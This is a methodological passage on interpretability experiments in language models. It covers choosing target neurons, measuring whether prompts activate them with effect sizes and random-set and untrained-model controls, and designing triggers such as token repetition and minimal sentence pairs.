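The fix is to split the prompts before recording anything, choose the neurons using one part, and measure their response on the other, held-out part. Of the 369 neurons that passed by chance, only about four would pass a 1% test on the held-out prompts, and only about two of these would differ in the same direction as before. Most neurons that really respond should pass again if there are enough prompts. The held-out prompts also give an unbiased estimate of the size of each chosen neuron's response, because they weren't used to choose the neurons.

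The held-out prompts must not repeat details from the selection prompts that a neuron could respond to instead of the intended property. If "king" appears in both sets, even in different sentences, a neuron that responds only to "king" can pass both tests and look like a neuron for male nouns in general. It is better to keep each noun and sentence pattern in only one set. In an experiment on duplicated text, no passage should appear in both sets. Any decision based on activations, such as the layer, token position or number of neurons, should be made using only the selection prompts.

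Holding out prompts does not remove a confound that both sets of prompts share. If the male nouns are shorter than the female ones in both the prompts used to choose the neurons and the held-out prompts, neurons that respond to short words will be chosen and will then pass the test.

Before the second test, the experimenter can estimate how many neurons passed the first by chance. If 1,500 neurons pass at the 1% level, the expected number of false positives is at most about 369, or a quarter of them. The actual number can be far from the expected one because neurons often vary together. To see how far, the experimenter can shuffle the labels that assign prompts to groups and repeat the selection many times.

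A related circularity affects probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. Researchers can rank neurons by how much a probe relies on them. Antverg and Belinkov (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, criticise judging such a ranking with the probe that produced it, because a good score may then reflect a good probe rather than a good ranking. They also show that the model does not always use the information a probe can extract from its neurons.

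Ablation can address the second problem. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) selected neurons in Llama-3 for parts of speech and disabled them. This changed the part of speech for 46.3% of verbs and 59.2% of adjectives, compared with 4.5% and 4.1% after disabling random neurons.

### Localizers from neuroscience

Neuroscientists also have to choose which units to study. They often use a localizer, a short experiment that contrasts two conditions to find the relevant regions in each person's brain. To find the language areas, for example, they compare brain activity when the person reads sentences and when the person reads strings of non-words.

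AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, gave language models 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words. They ranked units by a t-statistic comparing the two sets and called the top 1% the model's language units. These units are entries of the hidden state after each transformer block, not MLP neurons. Llama-3-8B has 32 blocks and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, so it has 131,072 units. Because the hidden state is a running sum across layers, setting one of its entries to zero can disturb much more than disabling a single neuron does.

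Disabling the language units, 0.125% of all units chosen by their t-values, clearly lowered the scores of ten models on three language benchmarks. Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by their pooled standard deviation, was 0.8, compared with 0.1 for random units. When 1% of units were chosen this way and disabled, five models continued "The quick brown fox" with gibberish, but four of the five still produced "jumps over the lazy dog" when a random 1% were disabled instead. AlKhamissi and colleagues also recorded the language units' responses to new sentences and non-words. The responses resembled those of the brain's language areas, which are strongest for sentences and weakest for scrambled non-words.

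Hanna and colleagues doubt that this shows a language network. They argue that a search for activation differences tends to find outlier units, whose activations can be up to 20 times larger than those of other units in the same layer, and that disabling these outliers severely impairs a model whatever their role. Large activations alone can't explain the selection, since multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 leaves t unchanged. But the objection exposes a weakness in the control, because a random set may contain few outliers. A fairer control would use random units matched to the selected ones by their usual activation size.

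AlKhamissi and colleagues had less success with two other localizers. They found signs of units specialised for demanding reasoning in three of ten models, and for theory of mind (the ability to work out what other people believe) in four of the ten.

*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) examined theory of mind and mathematical ability in 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, which also accept images. The models had 3 to 90 billion parameters. For theory of mind, the localizer contrasted 10 stories in which a character has a false belief with 10 stories in which a photograph or other picture is out of date. For mathematics, it contrasted 100 sums using numbers between 100 and 200 with 100 sums using numbers between 1 and 20.

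Jamaa and colleagues took the 1% of block outputs with the highest t in each contrast (the top set) and the 1% with the lowest (the bottom set). They also drew 15 random sets of the same size for each model. They zeroed the units in each set, then measured the change in accuracy on three theory-of-mind benchmarks and three mathematical or visual reasoning benchmarks.

Disabling the top set did not lower accuracy significantly more than disabling the control sets on any benchmark, as it should have if the localizers worked. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, disabling the bottom set did significantly more damage than disabling either the top set or the random sets. When Jamaa and colleagues tested the models on theory of mind, disabling the units from the arithmetic localizer lowered accuracy more on all three benchmarks than disabling the units from the theory-of-mind localizer.

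The paper gives two possible explanations for the failure. The prompts may cover too little of each ability, since the arithmetic localizer uses only addition and subtraction. The paper suggests adding multiplication, logic puzzles and memory tasks, and keeping only the units that several contrasts select. Or block outputs may be too coarse, in which case researchers should look at activations inside each block. These include the activations of MLP neurons, so the failure doesn't show that selecting neurons by contrast would fail.

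Units that respond equally to both groups of prompts have a t near zero and fall in the middle of the ranking. Units with a very low t may respond much more strongly to the control prompts, such as the easy sums, which makes the result for the bottom set less strange. Jamaa and colleagues treat the bottom units as the least involved in the task, but units from the middle would be a better inactive control.

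The small number of stories is another likely weakness. With 10 in each group, chance alone would make about 1% of units appear to respond more strongly to the false-belief stories by at least 1.1 standard deviations, and the top set contains exactly 1% of units. But the arithmetic localizer used ten times as many prompts and did no better, so adding more prompts of the same kind may not be enough.

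In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) built larger and more varied theory-of-mind localizers. They used GPT-5 to write 100 new items for each condition, covering false beliefs, communication, economic games and moral intent. The usual test pools all target items and all control items, and they added a stricter conjunctive rule from neuroscience. Unlike the earlier work, which used few stories, they report causal evidence for theory-of-mind units. They also report evidence that models reuse these units to interpret language in context, though they describe this evidence as suggestive overall.

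### Selecting the neurons twice

Another way to check a target set is to select it again from different prompts and see how many neurons recur. The Jaccard index measures this for two sets A and B:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard index, J, is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. If two selections of 37 neurons share 20, they contain 54 different neurons, so J is 20/54, or 0.37. Two random sets of 37 neurons from GPT-2 Small would share 0.04 neurons on average, so an index well below 1 can still be far above chance.

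The index also depends on the sizes of the sets. If a set of 37 lies entirely inside a set of 369, J is only 0.10. Hanna and colleagues therefore report both the index, which they call intersection over union, and recall, the share of one set that the other contains.

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) reports this check for 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models. For each phenomenon, the researchers split 1,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, into two halves. They used each half to select the top 1% of units, ranked by the t-value of the difference in absolute activation. As in the localizer studies, the units were block outputs.

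Averaged over the models, the two halves shared between 63% and 95% of the selected units, depending on the phenomenon. For sets of equal size, this is a Jaccard index of roughly 0.46 to 0.91. Random selection would give an overlap of 1%. Kryvosheieva and colleagues also took only the grammatical sentences, labelled half of them "ungrammatical" at random, and repeated the procedure, which gave an overlap of 1.03%. This overlap should have been high if the method simply picked outlier units every time, so the result counters part of the objection from Hanna and colleagues.

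A computer program generated the sentences from templates, which could have made the two halves too similar. So Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated the selection for some of the phenomena on other collections of sentences, and still found substantial overlap.

A set of neurons that recurs may still respond to more than the property in its label. Two tests of agreement between determiners and nouns, one changing the noun and the other the determiner, shared 86% of their units. This overlap makes sense, but it means the units are not specific to either test. Experimenters can detect such overlap by comparing the target sets for different properties before they name the neurons.

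Units that recur may still have little effect on the output. Kryvosheieva and colleagues selected units on one half of the pairs, set them to zero, and tested the model on the other half. Accuracy fell by 7.61% on average, compared with 1.68% when random units were set to zero, but the average drop varied by model, from 0.76% in a DeepSeek model to 20.91% in a Gemma model. They found no significant relationship between how consistently a phenomenon's units recurred and how much accuracy fell without them.

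## Measuring whether the trigger moved the neurons

Once the target set is fixed, the experimenter has to show that the trigger makes it more active. This measurement is called the manipulation check, a term from psychology, where researchers who use a story to make people grateful first check that the readers do feel grateful. *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026) applies this kind of check to the answers a language model generates. A prompt-trigger experiment applies it to recorded activations instead.

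Two places to record within a neuron, three ways to handle token positions, two ways to combine neurons and three baselines already give 36 ways to turn recordings into a result, and much of the largest effect among them may be due to chance. Researchers should therefore use the selection prompts to choose both the neurons and the method, before running any held-out prompt.

### What to record, and at which token

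The check should use a neuron's activation, not the weighted sum that enters the nonlinearity, because only the activation affects the hidden state. If a trigger raises the weighted sum of a GELU neuron from 2 to 4, the activation rises from 1.95 to 4.00. The same increase in the sum from −4 to −2 only moves the activation from about 0 to −0.05, which barely changes the neuron's effect on the rest of the model. The weighted sum is still worth recording as a second measure, because it can show that a trigger is pushing an inactive neuron in the right direction but not far enough.

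The last token of the prompt is a common place to measure, since the model makes its next prediction there. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) uses it in searching for prompts that activate sparse-autoencoder features. But a neuron may respond at "man" in "The man said that" and be inactive again by "that". The earlier activation can still affect the prediction, because attention heads in later layers can carry the neuron's output to later positions. Plotting activations by position on the selection prompts shows where the neuron responds.

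Cardoso and colleagues also measure how concentrated a response is. They divide the highest activation in a text by the sum of the activations at all its tokens, then average over texts. A unit that is active at a single token scores 1, and one equally active at 100 tokens scores 0.01. The same calculation would need absolute values for MLP neurons, because their activations can be negative, unlike those of the features in the study.

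Averaging activations over positions works well for a sustained response but dilutes a brief one, such as neuron 11.2870's response to duplicated text. If a neuron reaches 8 at five tokens and stays at 0 elsewhere, its mean is 0.4 over 100 tokens and 0.2 over 200. Taking the maximum preserves the brief response, but the maximum tends to rise with prompt length, because appending words leaves earlier activations unchanged and so can't lower it.

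The bias can be large. Suppose a neuron does not respond to the trigger and its activations at different tokens are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its maximum activation averages 2.51 over 100 tokens and 2.75 over 200. Doubling the passage length therefore raises the average maximum by 0.24, more than half the standard deviation of the maximum across passages (about 0.42). Real activations at neighbouring tokens are correlated, which usually makes the rise smaller.

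In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) chose the maximum partly to reduce sensitivity to length. The maximum is less sensitive to length than a sum, but it still tends to rise as the text gets longer. They inserted only a few tokens into each text, so this bias was probably small, but it would be serious with a trigger that doubles the text. The simplest remedy is to compare windows of equal length at the same positions, leaving out the first token, where activations are often extreme regardless of the prompt.

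### One score for several neurons

Neurons differ widely in scale, so a plain average over the target set mostly reflects the neurons with the largest activations. Cardoso and colleagues deal with this by dividing each activation by the highest value that the unit reaches in a large dataset. That value depends on one extreme text and on the size of the dataset. A steadier choice is the neuron's standard deviation on ordinary text, which gives the score

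S = (1/k) × Σ (aᵢ / sᵢ)

where k is the number of neurons in the target set, aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, and sᵢ is its standard deviation on texts that the experiment does not otherwise use. If the target set includes neurons that the trigger should make less active, the experimenter reverses their signs first.

The average doesn't show whether the neurons responded evenly. S changes by the same amount when ten neurons each rise by 0.5 standard deviations as when one rises by 5 and the other nine don't change, so the report should also include each neuron's change.

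The usual baseline is S on a matched control prompt. Comparing two opposite triggers measures only the gap between them, which could come from a rise under one, a fall under the other, or both. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave each model example sentences labelled 0 or 1 according to its own activations along a chosen direction in the hidden state. They then instructed the model to imitate one of the labels and compared its activations under the two instructions. To find out whether the prompts pushed activations beyond their ordinary range, they also had to measure activations without any such instruction.

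### Cohen's d

A change in S of 0.6 is hard to judge without knowing how much S varies from prompt to prompt. Cohen's d takes this variation into account:

d = (mean on triggered prompts − mean on control prompts) / s_pooled

s_pooled = √{[(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²] / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)}

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of prompts in the two groups, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of S within them. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Ma and colleagues used these cut-offs to test features that seemed to respond to reasoning. They inserted a few of each feature's most activating tokens into text without reasoning and called the feature token-driven if d reached 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant.

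The cut-offs are less informative for activations than for people. A person's answers vary from day to day, but a model run twice on the same prompt computes the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences. All the variation in S therefore comes from the prompts the experimenter chose. If those prompts are fifty nearly identical sentences, the standard deviation of S is very small, and a trivial change can produce a d of 5. The raw change should therefore always appear next to d.

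With few prompts, d is also imprecise. Li and colleagues estimate its standard error as

SE = √[(n₁ + n₂)/(n₁n₂) + d²/(2(n₁ + n₂))]

and take 1.96 standard errors on either side as a 95% confidence interval. For a d of 0.8, the interval runs from 0.16 to 1.44 with 20 prompts per group, and from 0.51 to 1.09 with 100.

### Counting prompts and using pairs

The n in these formulas is the number of prompts, not the number of tokens. Tokens in one prompt share a topic, a style and much of their context, so their activations tend to be correlated. Twenty prompts of 100 tokens give 2,000 activations per neuron. If the correlation between tokens of the same prompt is 0.2, these carry about as much information about the mean as 96 independent values (2,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.2)). Treating all 2,000 as independent makes the standard error about 4.6 times too small. Reducing each prompt to a single value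 of S before calculating anything else avoids the problem.

Prompts can also depend on each other. If 50 prompts fill five sentence templates with different nouns, and the claim is about sentences in general, the experimenter should average within each template and use n = 5. A similar problem arises in studies of outputs that sample several replies to each prompt. *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* (2026) reports 27 replies per condition, three to each of nine prompts. For a claim about new prompts, n is closer to nine.

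Most trigger experiments pair each triggered prompt with its own control. The mean change in S within pairs, divided by the standard deviation of those changes, is d_z. Multiplying d_z by the square root of the number of pairs gives the t-statistic of a paired test. Pairing removes variation that both prompts share, such as a sentence pattern that activates the neurons with or without the trigger.

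If the two groups have equal standard deviations and the correlation between paired scores is r,

d_z = d / √(2(1 − r))

When the correlation between paired scores is r = 0.5, d and d_z are equal, but at r = 0.9 d_z is 2.2 times as large as d. A report that gives only "effect size 1.8" is ambiguous. The cut-offs of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 apply to d, so it makes sense to report d for the size of the effect and use the paired test for its significance. Ma and colleagues compared each text with a copy that contained extra tokens, but used a test for independent groups. When paired scores are positively correlated, that test is more likely to miss a real effect than to produce a false positive.

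### Comparing the target set with the rest of the layer

Besides the target set, the trigger changes the input to the layer's other neurons, many of which may become more active at once. Even a large, precisely measured d therefore doesn't show that the trigger activates the target set selectively.

To find out how unusual the target set's change in S is, the experimenter draws many random sets of neurons of the same size and calculates the change for each. If the target set spans several layers, each random set should take as many neurons from each layer as the target set does. The specificity score is the percentage of random sets whose change is smaller than the target set's. The comparison needs no further runs of the model, because a single run can record every neuron in a layer.

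The same comparison gives a p-value. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) give a formula for a related test, which here becomes

p = (1 + number of random sets that change at least as much) / (1 + number of random sets)

Comparing the target with 999 random sets can give a p-value as low as 0.001, but comparing it with only three cannot give one below 0.25. *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* steered one target neuron and three random neurons, and three AI raters scored the replies for social distance. All three raters scored the target well above every random neuron. The size of the gap is some evidence that the target differs from random neurons, but it would rank first out of four by chance a quarter of the time.

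A target set can get a high specificity score even when many other neurons respond just as strongly. Suppose that the target set has three neurons and that 10% of the layer responds as strongly as they do, while the rest doesn't change. A random set matches the target only if all three of its neurons come from that 10%, which happens about once in 1,000 draws. The target set therefore scores 99.9%, even though about 300 other neurons in a layer of GPT-2 Small respond just as much. Researchers can detect this by counting the neurons outside the target set that change by at least as much as the average target neuron.

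Li and colleagues measured specificity with a ratio they call control precision, which is the absolute d on the direction a prompt targets divided by the average absolute d over all the directions they tested. The directions were principal components, ordered by how much the model's activations vary along them. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote its own sentences, the ratio was above 1 on average for components 1 to 32 and below 1 for components 128 to 512, so prompts aimed at the later components tended to move the intended direction less than the average direction. Even for the early components, prompts aimed at a given direction usually moved it less than prompts aimed at other directions did. The rank of the target effect shows how rare it is, which the ratio does not measure.

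### An invented example

Suppose that an experimenter has chosen three neurons, A, B and C, from the last layer of GPT-2 Small because they seem to respond to male nouns. The test uses six new pairs of prompts, each with its own sentence pattern and its own pair of nouns, one male and one female. All the figures below are invented. At the last token of the first pair, the recordings are:

| Neuron | Usual standard deviation | Control prompt | Triggered prompt |
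|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Dividing by the usual standard deviations gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4 for the control prompt, so S is 0.4. For the triggered prompt, the values are 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0, and S is 1.0. The same calculation for all six pairs gives:

| Pair | S, control | S, triggered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
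| 2 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Mean | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.6 |

The target set clearly became more active. The standard deviations are 0.26 for the control prompts and 0.20 for the triggered ones, which pool to 0.23, so d is 0.6/0.23, or about 2.6. The changes have a standard deviation of 0.13, so d_z is 4.7. The paired t-statistic is 11.6 with five degrees of freedom.

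The experimenter then draws 999 random sets of three neurons from the same layer. Their average change is 0.03, and four of the sets rise by 0.6 or more. The specificity score is 995/999, or 99.6%, and p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. The trigger passes the manipulation check because the target set rose consistently and by much more than nearly all the random sets.

Now suppose that the experimenter had accidentally put a comma at the end of every triggered prompt. The six pairs give the same values of S as before, so d is still 2.6. But the random sets now rise by 0.55 on average, and 380 of the 999 rise by 0.6 or more. The specificity score drops to 62%, and p is 0.38. Nearly all of the target set's rise comes from a change across the whole layer, probably because the model is now processing a comma where the control prompt has a word. The target set therefore became more active, but not specifically,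 and any later effect on the output could just as well come from the rest of the layer.

### Graded triggers

Some triggers vary in amount. A passage can appear two, four or eight times, and a prompt can mention a small or a large dose of a drug. A dose-response curve plots the activation against the amount, and can show whether the response grows steadily, appears only above a threshold or levels off. Testing only with and without the trigger cannot show this. The curve can also rule out some rival explanations, because a difference that stays the same at every dose cannot by itself explain a response that keeps growing.

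The AI company Anthropic used a trigger prompt to study emotion vectors, which are directions in a model's activations, not single neurons. In the prompt, a user says they have taken a certain amount of the painkiller Tylenol and asks for advice. As the amount rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the reply, and the "calm" vector became less active.

The numbers in these prompts get larger as the amount of the drug rises. *From Stories to Features* (2026) repeated the experiment on three open models, added ibuprofen and cough syrup, and included as a control a prompt in which only a number of steps increased. It subtracted the response to the steps prompt from the average response to the drug prompts. Its curves are weaker evidence than they look because they show only the two vectors per model that scored highest on this same measure, with one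 random direction for comparison. Choosing the vectors using some drugs and testing them on another would avoid this circularity.

Length is a confound when a prompt repeats text, but the experimenter can hold it constant by adding unrelated text to the shorter versions. Li and colleagues raised the number of labelled examples from 0 to 256 and found that the effect on the target direction grew. Their prompts also got longer, but at each step they compared two instructions that followed the same number of examples, so a general effect of length should largely cancel.

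To analyse a graded trigger, the experimenter should fit a slope to each prompt separately and then average the slopes, because an average curve can rise smoothly even when many of the individual prompts' curves do not. *Repetition Without Exclusivity* (2026) found this in small language models, using a measure of priming in the outputs, not activations. Average priming increased with repetition in every combination of model size and training length, but in the largest models with the longest training, it increased at every step for only 12 of 25 items.

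High doses can also change what the experiment measures. *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* steered a model towards gratitude. The lowest dose had a weaker effect than a real prompt (d_z = −0.85) and the highest had a stronger one (d_z = 1.20), but only 72% of the answers at the highest dose were readable enough to score. In the study of social stance, replies became colder as the steering increased, but at the strongest setting they became vaguer instead. A prompt trigger can fail in a similar way if a model treats 50 copies of a passage as corrupted text.

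### The untrained-model control

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because the standard analysis tested many places in the brain without correcting for chance, it found regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. Méloux and colleagues show that methods for interpreting AI models can fail in the same way. They gave BERT, an older language model, random weights and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. Some components of its activations still correlated with whether a review was positive or negative.

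A correction for multiple tests removes these correlations, but such corrections cannot fix the problem shown by a second experiment. Méloux and colleagues trained probes to predict sentiment from each layer of a trained BERT, and the probes did much better than guessing at every layer. They then trained the same probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The probes on the trained model were not significantly better than those on the random copies at any layer, although the later layers showed an upward trend. For parts of speech, the trained model did better than the random copies only in the middle layers. The words themselves carry much of the information the probes need, and random layers preserve it.

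Neurons chosen for their response to a trigger can have a large d and a specificity score near 100% even in an untrained network. Each neuron in such a network has random input weights, so any trigger that changes the hidden state also changes the weighted sum of nearly every neuron, raising it in roughly half of them. Selecting neurons by contrast picks those with the largest rises. If the held-out prompts contain the same trigger words, their sums will rise again.

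The control is to repeat the whole procedure on copies of the model with random weights. This includes choosing the neurons, since neuron 412 in a random copy has nothing to do with neuron 412 in the trained model. The experimenter calculates d for each copy's own target set and counts how many copies have a d at least as high as the trained model's. The p-value formula is the same as for random sets, with copies in place of sets. If no copy does as well as the trained model, 20 copies give a p-value of 0.048 and 100 copies give 0.0099. Comparing d is better than comparing raw activations, which may have a very different scale in a random network.

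Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared three ways to build the copies using Pythia models: replacing all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals, doing the same but keeping the trained embeddings, and using the published weights from before training began. They trained sparse autoencoders on each version and had another language model describe the features and test the descriptions. In many settings, the descriptions were about as accurate for random models as for trained ones. Features from the random models tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens and, unlike features from the trained models, did not become more abstract in later layers.

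Whether the randomized copies of the model should keep the trained embeddings depends on the claim. With random embeddings, the vectors for "man", "king" and "uncle" are unrelated, so neurons chosen on some male nouns should not respond reliably to new ones. Trained embeddings may already place male nouns close together, and a random layer could pass that similarity on. If the trained model beats only the copies with random embeddings, the response depends on training, but perhaps only on the training of the embeddings. If it also beats the copies that keep the trained embeddings, training the later layers contributes to the response too.

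Heap and colleagues found that the weights from before training resembled the trained model less than the other two versions did, possibly because weights change in size during training. Random copies with the same mean and variance as the trained weights are therefore the stricter comparison.

If the trained model does no better than its random copies, the trigger still made the target neurons more active, but an untrained network would give a similar result. The response is therefore not evidence that the model has learned to detect the property in the neurons' label.

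## Writing a trigger by hand

After choosing the target neurons and a way to measure their activity, the experimenter needs a prompt that increases it. They can repeat part of the text, change one word in an otherwise identical sentence, or tell the model what to do. Each method also changes something other than the intended property, and finding out what takes much of the effort. Phrases that someone has trained a model to react to are a separate case, because the training creates the response.

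### Repeating a token

Duplicating a passage, as in the experiment on entropy neurons, varies whether the model has seen the text before. Repeating a single token also lets the experimenter vary the number of copies, from one to thousands, while keeping the token and the text before it the same. Yona and colleagues used this trigger on LLaMA-2 and three other models, where a few neurons respond both to long runs of one token and to the first token of a prompt.

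These units are called sink neurons after the attention sink, a pattern in many language models where later tokens give the first token of the prompt far more attention than its content would explain. In LLaMA-2, this begins in the first attention layer, where the heads tend to score a token low against itself and higher against other tokens. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so all its attention goes to itself, and each head outputs only that token's value vector. This unmixed output marks the token as first. In the second MLP layer, the sink neurons respond by adding a very long vector to the hidden state, which attracts attention in later layers.

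The mark therefore depends on what a token attends to, not directly on its position. Suppose a prompt consists only of copies of "poem". The position encoding in these models affects queries and keys but not values, so in the first attention layer every copy has the same value vector, v. A weighted average of identical vectors is v again, whether there is one copy or a thousand. If other text comes first, a head's output at the last copy is

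output = (1 − p) × v + p × (weighted average value of the earlier text)

where p is the share of attention that goes to the earlier text. If that text has k tokens, there are n copies of "poem", and all attention scores lie between −B and B, then

p ≤ (k/n) × e^(2B)

As n grows, p approaches zero and the head's output approaches v, its output for "poem" alone. Yona and colleagues prove that the model's final representation of the last repeat also converges to that of a prompt containing only that token.

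An invented example shows why this can take so many repeats. If there are five earlier tokens and every token has the same attention score, ten repeats bring p down to 33%. But these heads give other tokens higher scores than the repeated one. If each earlier token scores 4 points higher than each repeat, p is 96% after ten repeats and 21% after a thousand.

Yona and colleagues measured the effect through the norm of the hidden state, which is its length as a vector. For three repeated words in LLaMA-2, the norm after the second MLP layer rose with the number of repeats until it was close to that of the marker that opens every prompt, far above the average for ordinary text. The number of repeats needed to create a sink differed widely between models:

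| Model | Repeats | Layer | Sink neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 7B | 450 | 2 | 7003 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 1,000 | 1 | 7890, 10411 |
| Llama-3 8B Instruct | 4,000 | 1 | 198, 2427 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 1,200 | 1 | 7310, 8572 |

Layer numbers start from zero. The token matters too, since repeating "Another", "bit" or "dust" created no sink in LLaMA-2. An experimenter who tried only "dust", or stopped at 100 repeats, would wrongly conclude that repetition does not activate these neurons. Yona and colleagues also caution that the first attention layer behaved this way only in LLaMA-2, so the other models may mark the first token differently.

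They first listed the neurons that add the longest vectors to the hidden state at the opening marker. They then set these candidates to zero and kept the ones whose removal clearly shortened the hidden states of repeated tokens. Setting the resulting sink neurons to zero shortened the hidden states at both the opening marker and the repeats. The neurons were selected partly for their effect on the repeats, so the drop there is not an independent test. It is still informative that any of them affected repeated tokens, because the candidates were chosen for their effect at the opening marker.

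The two inputs look nothing alike, so the mechanism gives a better label than either input. These neurons respond to a token whose attention has returned little except its own value. Leaving out the first token when averaging activations is usually sensible, but here it would remove the evidence for the second input. Whenever the trigger involves repetition, it helps to record the first token separately.

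An intervention can avoid the overlap in LLaMA-2, which no prompt can do. Yona and colleagues fixed one of the two factors in neuron 7890's activation at every position after the first, using that factor's value on the prompt's second token. This removes the neuron's response to repeats without changing its response to the first token. In their examples, the model then kept repeating a word as instructed instead of drifting into unrelated text. Scores on five standard benchmarks changed by between −1.8 and +1.0 points across three models.

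Each extra copy of the token also makes the prompt longer. A control prompt that replaces all but the last copy with varied tokens keeps the length and the last token's position the same, but its text is much harder to predict.

### Changing one word in a pair

Psychologists who study language have spent decades writing pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, and these pairs work as triggers with little change. Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language Competence Neurons*, gave three sets of them to GPT-2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model:

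- Sound and shape: 20 pairs of invented words. People tend to match words like "takete" with spiky shapes and words like "maluma" with round ones.
- Sound and gender: 16 pairs of sentence openings with invented names, such as "Although Pelcrad was sick" and "Although Pelcra was sick". People more often take the name ending in a vowel to be a woman's.
- Implicit causality: 32 pairs that differ in the verb. After "Gary scared Anna because", people usually continue with something about Gary, and after "Gary feared Anna because", with something about Anna.

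The measure was the score of the expected next token minus the score of the alternative, for instance "he" minus "she" after "scared". Both answers must be single tokens. "Spiky" is more than one token in GPT-2, so the shape task used the letters A and B as answers, with their meanings swapped across prompts so that a general preference for one letter would cancel out.

Duan and colleagues split the prompts in half and used one half to choose neurons. For each neuron, they multiplied its activation by the gradient of log(p(expected)/p(rival)) and summed the results over prompts. With a well-made pair of sentences, this comes close to selection by contrast. Let a₁ be a neuron's activation after "scared", a₂ its activation after "feared", and g the gradient for "he" over "she". The expected answer reverses between the two sentences, so the sum is a₁g − a₂g, or (a₁ − a₂)g, if g is about the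 same in both. A neuron that always favours "he" by the same amount therefore has a sum of about zero. This cancellation works only if both sentences of a pair are in the half used for selection.

On the other half of the prompts, Duan and colleagues zeroed or doubled the activations of the top 5 or top 50 neurons. The table gives the average score difference on these test prompts.

| Intervention | Sound–shape | Sound–gender | Implicit causality |
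|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Top 5 set to zero | −0.06 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Top 50 set to zero | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Random 50 set to zero | −0.12 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Top 5 doubled | −0.25 | 0.74 | 1.14 |
| Top 50 doubled | −0.38 | 1.13 | 3.47 |
| Random 50 doubled | −0.15 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

The result for implicit causality is convincing. The unmodified model clearly showed the effect (p < 0.001), modifying 50 of its roughly 307,000 neurons was enough to remove nearly all of it, and modifying random neurons made almost no difference. The sound–gender result is weaker than it looks in the table, because the model's original preference was only marginal (p = 0.053 in a one-sided test, which would be about 0.11 in a two-sided test).

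GPT-2-XL did not associate sounds with shapes, and Duan and colleagues suggest that it may therefore lack specialised neurons for this task. The experiment can't really show that, because they chose neurons for their contribution to the correct answer. When the model has no preference for the correct answer, that choice is mostly noise. GPT-2-XL could still contain neurons that respond to spiky-sounding words without affecting whether it answers A or B. Finding them would require comparing activations on the two kinds of word. The experiments on the other two tasks also lack this comparison. Their interventions test how the neurons affect the output, not how strongly the verb or the name activates them.

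The two prompts in a pair differ by only one word, but changing that word can change more than the property being tested. "Scared" and "feared" differ in frequency and meaning as well as in which person they present as the cause. Using many verbs averages out the peculiarities of each, but not differences between the two classes as a whole. Even the names, which differ by only one letter, may not be well matched, because the model receives tokens rather than letters or sounds. "Pelcrad" and "Pelcra" may split into different tokens, or even different numbers of tokens, which would shift the position of every later word. The experimenter should run each pair through the tokenizer before recording anything.

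### Telling the model what to think about

An instruction can leave the measured text unchanged. In *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) told 25 open models with 4 to 744 billion parameters to copy a neutral sentence exactly, and added an instruction such as "Think about bread while you write". The benchmark combines 50 sentences with ten concepts.

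Kowalski and colleagues measured directions in the hidden state. To get the direction for bread, they recorded the hidden state at the end of the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 99 unrelated words. They then measured how far the hidden states of the copied tokens extended along this direction. Most of the benchmark's six measures use d′, which resembles Cohen's d but divides by the standard deviation of the baseline prompts alone.

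| Measure | What it tests | Range over 25 models |
|---|---|---|
| Engage | rise after "think about" | 0.74 to 16.06 |
| Suppress | fall below the baseline after "do not think about" | −0.35 to 1.45 |
| Dial Rank | whether intensities 1 to 4 come out in order | 0.35 to 1.00 |
| Temporal Control | whether the rise falls in the requested part of the sentence | −0.22 to 6.77 |
| Coverage | rise at the weakest type of word | −0.54 to 4.03 |
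| Layer Targeting | whether the rise is concentrated in the requested layer | −0.035 to 0.054 |

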